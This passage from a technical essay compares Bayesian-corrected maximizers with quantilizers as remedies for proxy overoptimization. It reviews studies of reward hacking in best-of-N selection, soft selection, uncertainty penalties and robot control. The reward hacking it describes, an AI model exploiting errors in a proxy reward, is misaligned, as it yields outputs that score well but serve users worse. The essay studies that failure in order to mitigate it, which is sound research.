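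Shrinking the proxy would not avoid the problem, because the proof begins with proxies that already equal the expected true value of each outcome, given what the designer has communicated, and even these need the full number of bits. But the theorem doesn't cover an agent that keeps learning what people want while it acts, which Marklund and colleagues list as a possible remedy.

Their other remedy is to limit how hard the agent optimizes. They start from the policies that do best in complete ignorance and impose a penalty for moving away from them that rises with KL divergence. They prove that for any information budget above zero, some proxy within the budget, combined with some level of optimization, beats those starting policies. The proof requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

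The limited agent resembles a quantilizer. It multiplies each policy's starting probability by exp(λ × proxy score) and rescales, where λ is the strength of optimization. If the scores span a range R, no policy becomes more than e^(λR) times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's cost bound applies with e^(λR) in place of 1/q. With λR = 2, for example, the expected cost is at most 7.4 times the expected cost under the starting probabilities.

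But the theorem only proves that a good setting exists, not how to find it or how large the improvement is. Neth considers a strategy called "chill optimization", which is to raise λ gradually and stop when outcomes get worse. As Neth points out, this requires knowing whether true value is falling, and we use a proxy because true value is hard to measure. The damage may also appear late or have a cause other than the increase in λ.

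### What each method has to know

A quantilizer needs only one figure, the average overestimate under the base distribution. In the contaminated pool this is 0.79, and the 1% of bad errors account for about half of it. An agent that knows only this figure and the distribution of scores would set q to 40%, which guarantees at least 0.36 however the overestimates are spread over the options. In this pool it receives 0.68. The corrected maximizer receives more than 0.68 unless it understates the rate of bad errors by a factor of more than about 70.

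An agent needs an error model to choose the q that gives the best quantilizer's 1.38, and that model may be wrong. An agent that mistakenly believes 0.1% of errors are bad would choose a q of about 0.45%. In the real pool, the top 0.45% of raw scores consists entirely of bad errors, so this quantilizer receives about 0.01, while a corrected maximizer with the same belief receives 1.8. Quantilizing protects an agent from a wrong error model only if the agent chooses q without using that model.

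| | Corrected maximizer | Quantilizer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must know | How errors and true values are distributed among the options it rates highest | The average overestimate under the base distribution |
| Must have | A way to find the option with the highest posterior mean | A way to sample from a trusted base distribution |
| Useful evidence | Checks on high-scoring options | Checks on ordinary options |
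| If that knowledge is wrong | No general limit on the loss | The guarantee falls by the extra average cost divided by q |

The average cost is easier to learn when people have done similar things many times and no single action can do much harm. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, and 1,000 checked actions have an average cost of 0.02. The standard error is then at most about 0.004, so a cautious agent might assume an average of 0.03. In the earlier example with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, assuming 0.03 instead of 0.02 lowers the guaranteed value only from 0.80 to about 0.76. The agent gets this guarantee without learning anything about errors at the top of the ranking.

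Quantilization loses its advantage if most of the average harm comes from disasters too rare to show up in a sample, since the average is then no easier to estimate than the tail. The advantage also disappears for a new kind of task that nobody has performed safely, because there is no trusted behaviour to sample from. Carey showed that it is weaker where the proxy can be badly wrong in both directions. In A/B testing, where a company can learn and check its error model, the corrected maximizer is the better choice.

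An agent can also combine the two methods by ranking options with its corrected estimates and then drawing at random from the top 1%. The quantilizer's bound still applies, so the average overestimate among the top 1% can be at most 100 times the average over the whole pool. For the agent that believes the rate is 0.01%, the corrected estimates are too high by about 0.0005 on average over the pool, so its forecast can be too high by at most about 0.05.

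This agent receives about 1.85, compared with 0.5 when it maximized the same estimates. The agent that assumes one in a million also receives about 1.85, compared with 0.01. Their error models are badly wrong about only a few hundred options, about 2% of the 10,000 each agent draws from. If the error model is right, drawing at random gives the agent about 0.5 less than the 2.33 it could have had.

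## Evidence from choosing among language-model outputs

Language models make both remedies easy to test, because an experimenter can draw as many answers to a prompt as they like. In best-of-N, the language model generates N answers, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. If the prompt is a maths problem with a known solution, the experimenter can check whether the chosen answer is right. The language model supplies the base distribution, the reward model's score is the proxy, and correctness is the true value.

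### Best-of-N as a rough quantilizer

Best-of-N is a naive maximizer over the N sampled answers, but it behaves roughly like a quantilizer with q = 1/N over all the answers the language model could have written.

Suppose a given answer scores higher than a share u of the language model's answers. Best-of-N selects it if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). The answer could be any of the N draws, so best-of-N multiplies its base probability by N × u^(N−1). Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this formula to analyse best-of-N in *Whether or Where?*. The multiplier is at most N. A quantilizer with q = 1/N multiplies base probabilities by N for the top 1/N of answers and by zero for the rest, so the two rules have the same bound on expected cost.

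Best-of-N is less efficient than a quantilizer. When N is large, only about 63% of its picks come from the top 1/N of answers. With N = 10, its pick outscores 91% of the language model's answers on average, while a 10% quantilizer's pick outscores 95%. An 18% quantilizer would also average 91%, but would limit expected harm to 5.5 times the language model's own, instead of 10 times. The difference in true value can still be small. In the earlier contaminated pool, the top-scoring answer out of 100 samples had a true value of about 1.1, compared with 1.05 for a 1% quantilizer's pick.

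The bound of N holds for any rule that picks one of N sampled answers, because an answer's chance of appearing among the N draws is at most N times its base probability. An agent that samples N answers and picks the one with the highest posterior mean therefore also has the quantilizer's protection.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so here too a correction can improve the answer only if it reorders the candidates.

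### How often extra samples do harm

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published a well-known demonstration of the problem, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the score from a fixed "gold" reward model as the true value and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. When they chose the answer with the highest proxy score out of N, its gold score first rose and then fell as N grew. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization.

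More recent results suggest that the fall is common with some reward models and rare with others. Gui and colleagues analysed public data with 32 answers per prompt, written by four language models. The prompts covered five tasks: maths, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Thirteen reward models had scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. Because the answers were fixed, only N and the reward model varied.

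In six of the 65 combinations, all of them in programming, answers in the top eighth of scores were right less often than average. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and by N = 32 the drop was 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 17.1 with InternLM2-7B.

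Gui and colleagues also had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in two maths collections, and four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none of the accuracy curves showed a statistically supported fall up to N = 256. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answers to competition problems, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points by N = 256. Hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format produced no clear fall, so the missing question alone does not explain Tulu's failure.

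A curve that rises over the tested range of N may not keep rising at larger N. Best-of-N depends mainly on the top 1/N of scores, so sampling 32 answers per prompt gives little information about a fault confined to the top thousandth of scores.

### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model represents uncertainty about its own scores. An early example appeared in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), by Adam Yang and colleagues. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tests a successor by choosing among N outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, with N from 1 to 405. The three reward models compared learned from the same 40,000-example dataset, and a larger reward model supplied the gold scores. As N rose, the standard reward model scored its own choices higher than the other two scored theirs, but its choices received the lowest gold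 scores. The Bayesian model's choices received the highest.

One would expect this pattern if the Bayesian model reduced the optimizer's curse. But the new model also builds the reward from features differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, use shrinkage more explicitly. Their model estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to another. Standard training pushes that probability towards 1 for every pair in which people chose the first answer. Hong and colleagues add a prior under which every probability is equally likely, with a weight w. They prove that the best estimate for a single pair is then

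(1 + 1/w) / (2 + 1/w).

With w = 1 this is two thirds, the usual posterior mean after one observation. With w = 0.1 it is about 0.92. The theorem treats each training pair separately, as if the network could output any value for it, so it doesn't show that the model's predictions will be suitably uncertain for answers unlike any in its training data. Best-of-N with a large N tends to select such answers.

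### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Another approach keeps the reward model but lowers the scores of unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction error is large, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model scores accurately. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

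The test used answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The second network was trained only on answers to grade-school maths problems. The table gives the peak accuracy over all values of N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Rank answers by | Grade-school maths | Competition maths | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
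| Reward score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

At N = 512, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 points on grade-school maths and by 9.3 on BIG-Bench Hard. On the two harder sets, however, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer (last row) worked better than correcting the model's score. Much of the penalty's benefit may therefore have come from staying close to ordinary answers, which is also the idea behind a quantilizer.

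Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead derive the penalty from a confidence interval for each answer's reward, and pick the answer whose interval has the highest lower limit. The expected gap in reward between this answer and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of human comparisons, so four times as much data halves it. The intervals assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. If it depends on something else, an interval can be narrow and still miss the true reward.

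Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty lowers every score and ignores the prior mean, like the pessimistic lower bound in the three-option example. Taking a posterior mean differs because it shrinks scores toward the prior mean, which raises those below it.

Shrinkage and a penalty for uncertainty can disagree about which answer is best. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two answers both score −1, with error standard deviations of 1 and 3. Their posterior means are −0.5 and −0.1, so a maximizer that uses shrinkage picks the answer with the less reliable score, while any penalty for uncertainty favours the other answer.

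For high scores, Bayesian shrinkage and subtracting a multiple of the error's standard deviation both penalise uncertainty, but the second method's ranking depends on the multiple. Suppose true quality has a standard normal prior, one answer scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 1, and another scores 4 with an error standard deviation of 2. Their posterior means are 1.5 and 0.8, so the first answer is the better choice. Subtracting half a standard deviation gives 2.5 and 3, which wrongly favours the second answer. Subtracting two gives 1 and 0, in agreement with the posterior means. Users of this method usually choose the multiple by trying several. On grade-school maths, Yu and colleagues found that accuracy at N = 512 ranged from 72.5% with a light penalty to 81.0% with a heavy one.

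Experiments with pessimistic scores therefore show that information about uncertainty can improve selection. They don't test the corrected maximizer.

### Softening the selection

Soft best-of-N weakens the selection without changing the scores. It draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). With λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how to set λ or N.

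According to a theorem on the "inevitability of reward hacking", the average true value follows one of four patterns as N increases: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, or a fall followed by a rise. Only a rise followed by a fall is reward hacking, so the theorem does not show that reward hacking is inevitable in general.

The theorem is also too strong as stated, because it allows the true value to be any bounded, non-negative function of the score. Suppose an answer that outscores a share u of the others has a true value of u − u^10 + u^100. The average value under best-of-N is then

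N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 10) + N/(N + 100).

This rises to 0.55 at N = 4, falls to 0.45 around N = 26, and then climbs towards 1. The right condition comes from a theorem by Gui and colleagues, which states that the best-of-N curve cannot change direction more often than the curve relating true value to score rank. If that curve changes direction only once, the best-of-N curve can do so at most once.

As N grows, the average value of the answers best-of-N selects approaches that of the highest-scoring answers. If some smaller N gives a higher average value than this limit, the average must eventually fall as N increases.

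#### Setting the strength of selection

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the turning point using a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true values. The true values might come from a stronger reward model or another language model that takes too much compute to run on every answer. For soft best-of-N, HedgeTune raises λ until score rank and true value are no longer correlated among the answers the rule would select. If the curve turns more than once, this search can stop at the wrong peak.

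A synthetic test used 60,000 answers to one prompt. The proxy equaled the true value except at the top, where higher proxy scores meant lower true values. Even when this fault covered only the top 5% of scores, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

In a more realistic test, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Proxy reward models with 44 million parameters scored the answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true values. When the true value under best-of-N peaked and then declined, soft selection with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak and stayed there. When the proxy conflicted with the true value throughout, the best λ was zero.

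HedgeTune's data could also be used to correct the proxy scores. Pairs of scores and true values show the average true value at each score rank, which is the posterior mean for that rank. If these estimates are right, picking the candidate with the highest posterior mean does at least as well on average as any soft selection among the same N answers. In the synthetic test, this rule would pick an answer near the point where average true value starts to fall as the proxy score rises.

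Tuning λ may still be the better use of a small sample, because it requires estimating only one number. A correction requires estimating the whole curve, including the top, where labelled answers are scarcest.

Gui and colleagues compared two limits on selection, a cap on N and rank-based soft selection. They used half of each dataset to decide whether to reduce N and by how much, then measured accuracy on the other half. Over all 65 combinations, the cap gained 0.85 points over best-of-32, and soft selection gained 0.68. In the six combinations with bad top scores, both gained about 9 points.

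With the three reward models that hurt from the start, a cap can do no more than return to a random pick. Programs may get steadily worse as their scores from these models rise. If so, a corrected maximizer would choose the lowest-scoring programs and beat a random pick, but it would need enough labelled programs to establish that the pattern was real.

#### A limit that resembles quantilization

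Theoretical work also supports limiting the strength of selection. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge a selection rule by how often people would prefer its answer to an ordinary one. By this standard, best-of-N is optimal with a well-chosen N if the reward model usually agrees with the true ranking on pairs of ordinary answers, but it can fail when N is too large.

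Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant whose performance provably does not decay as N grows. It penalizes the rule for giving any answer more than M times that answer's base probability. A penalty strict enough to prevent this entirely would impose the quantilizer's cap with q = 1/M, and the rule with the best average proxy score would then be a quantilizer. They thus reach nearly the same limit as Taylor from a different standard of success, though someone still has to choose the limit's strength.

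### Training against the worst case

Developers can also build the caution into training instead of selecting among the language model's answers afterwards. The max-min method of Liu and colleagues, whose guarantee for correlated proxies appeared earlier, works in rounds. In each round, it collects behaviour from the current policy, estimates how far that policy has moved from the reference policy, and updates the current policy to raise the guaranteed value.

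One of the five test environments was a language model. A 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward, and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward. Liu and colleagues repeated each training run with five random seeds and compared the results with those of the earlier method, which penalizes movement away from the reference policy. Max-min training achieved a true reward competitive with the earlier method's, in addition to the better worst-case returns already mentioned.

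The better worst-case results are to be expected, since the method optimizes the worst case. Part of the gain also came from giving more training to the network that estimates movement from the reference policy. When Liu and colleagues gave the earlier method this extra training, its worst-case results improved too. Averaging the scores of several reward models, a common alternative, gave only a limited improvement in true reward on the language-model task.

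Another version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when the worst case satisfied that assumption. When the evaluation used features absent from training, its performance declined, while the original version's performance hardly changed. The choice between a corrected maximizer and a quantilizer involves the same trade-off.

### What the tails of the scores reveal

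The tail theorems suggest that selection is most dangerous when errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random token strings, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous.

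They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score extremely highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never generate it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35. Best-of-N would need an N of about 1.7 million to reach the same divergence.

These results make the most extreme form of Goodhart's law look unlikely for these two models. They don't show that strong selection is safe, because Kwa and colleagues measured scores, which combine true value and error. Kwa and colleagues also think that value and error are probably not independent. Gui and colleagues found that a Starling reward model with 7 billion parameters was among those harmful for programming. In the same study, the spread of scores at the top was worse than chance at predicting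 where a cap on N would help. The measured accuracy of the top-scoring answers was an excellent predictor, and the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how best-of-N can fail with light tails. It succeeds only if the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with a higher mean for right answers and a larger standard deviation for wrong ones. At small N the difference in means dominates and selection helps. At large N the difference in spread dominates, and accuracy falls towards zero. The crossover comes at roughly

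N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this is about 7. Reducing the larger standard deviation to 1.2 raises it to about 270,000, so a modest change in spread can determine whether anyone ever sees the failure.

We can also use the model to compare the two remedies. Suppose half the answers are right, the right answers' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. By Bayes' rule, an answer with a score of 1.8 is the most likely to be right.

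| Rule | Chance of a right answer |
| --- | --- |
| Random pick | 50% |
| Best-of-5 (the best N) | 65% |
| Best-of-20 | 59% |
| Best-of-100 | 45% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 21% |
| 35% quantilizer (the best q) | 67% |
| 1% quantilizer | 41% |
| Corrected maximizer with many candidates | 69% |

The corrected maximizer does best, but it beats a well-set quantilizer by only about 2 points. If the agent believes that the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2, it will look for a score of about 3.3 and expect to be right 79% of the time, but it will be right only 55% of the time. In this example, getting the strength of selection roughly right helps more than having the exact correction, although choosing the best N or q also takes some knowledge of the distributions.

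Yano and colleagues propose estimating the crossover without labels. They fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treat the group with the higher mean as the correct answers. This error model will mislead wherever wrong answers have the higher average score.

#### Adapting to the scores for each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also uses the distribution of scores to decide how hard to select. When few answers score close to the maximum, its method resembles soft best-of-N, with weights that grow exponentially with the score, but when many do, the weights grow only linearly. The paper calls the second case "heavy-tailed", which is an unusual use of the term.

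Linear weights put a very strict limit on how much an answer's probability can increase. If the average answer scores half the maximum and there are many candidates, no answer can become more than about twice as likely as it was under the language model.

Hsu and colleagues tested the rules on three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using four reward models and three sets of maths and chemistry questions. For each prompt, they drew up to 1,024 answers from the same pool of 4,096. In their plots, ordinary and soft best-of-N typically improved and then declined as N grew, while linear weighting stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached a higher peak than linear weighting and avoided the decline. A test on general instructions produced similar results.

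This supports adjusting the strength of selection to the prompt. It is weaker evidence that errors can be located from score distributions, because a prompt can have many high-scoring answers whether the answers are good or the reward model is easily fooled.

### Soft selection in robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection on simulated robots. A fixed control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a verifier simulated each one and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers added known errors to the verifier but left the control model and the robot's actual environment unchanged. They ran each of 60 task cases ten times under each condition.

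The table compares best-of-75 with the best soft-selection settings highlighted in the paper. Safe completion means finishing the task without breaking a safety rule.

| Verifier's error | Safe completion, best-of-75 → soft | Episodes with violations, best-of-75 → soft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Simulated arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
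| Object positions are noisy | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Without selection, 43.8% of episodes were completed safely and 10.3% had violations. So even ordinary best-of-75 was slightly better on average than no selection, and soft selection added 1 to 4 points of safe completion. With 600 episodes per condition, a gain of 4 points is only about one and a half standard errors if the episodes are independent. The highlighted settings are also the best of four tried on the same episodes, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates the gains.

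The harm was much larger on some tasks. On the hardest tasks involving people, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues then corrected the score by changing the relative weights of safety and progress so that the selected actions did well in an accurate simulator. With soft selection at N = 75, the new weights raised safe completion on these tasks from 68% to 86%.

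The correction did not carry over well to other tasks. Across 57 cases held out from the fitting, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9% with the same verifier error, and results got worse when the simulated arm responded too weakly. The new weights also changed how sharply the rule selected, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the correction from the effect of softer selection.

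### The missing direct comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a posterior-mean rule with a quantilizer on the same options. Existing studies compare soft selection with ordinary best-of-N, or pessimistic scores with uncorrected ones.

An early test of a quantilizer has the same limitation. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) put learning agents on a grid with one to four goal tiles truly worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The standard agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. After a million steps, the quantilizing agent had a similar displayed reward to the standard agent and a much higher true reward, though its results varied far more between runs. An agent that knew how often displayed rewards were corrupt might have avoided the tile altogether, but the experiment did not include one.

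The evidence from language models therefore supports each remedy only as an improvement on naive maximization. It favours limiting selection when nobody has labelled the answers, because a moderate N prevents much of the damage without an error model. If there are enough labels to find the best N, there may also be enough to estimate how likely the highest-scoring answers are to be right, which would make Bayesian shrinkage a serious alternative.

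An experimenter could compare the two rules directly on existing pools of answers. They would estimate posterior means from labelled answers to some prompts, choose the quantilizer's q without those labels, and apply both rules to the same candidates for new prompts. The corrected rule should do better on prompts like the labelled ones. Results on unfamiliar prompts would be more informative, because the error model may be wrong there, while the quantilizer's bound still holds.
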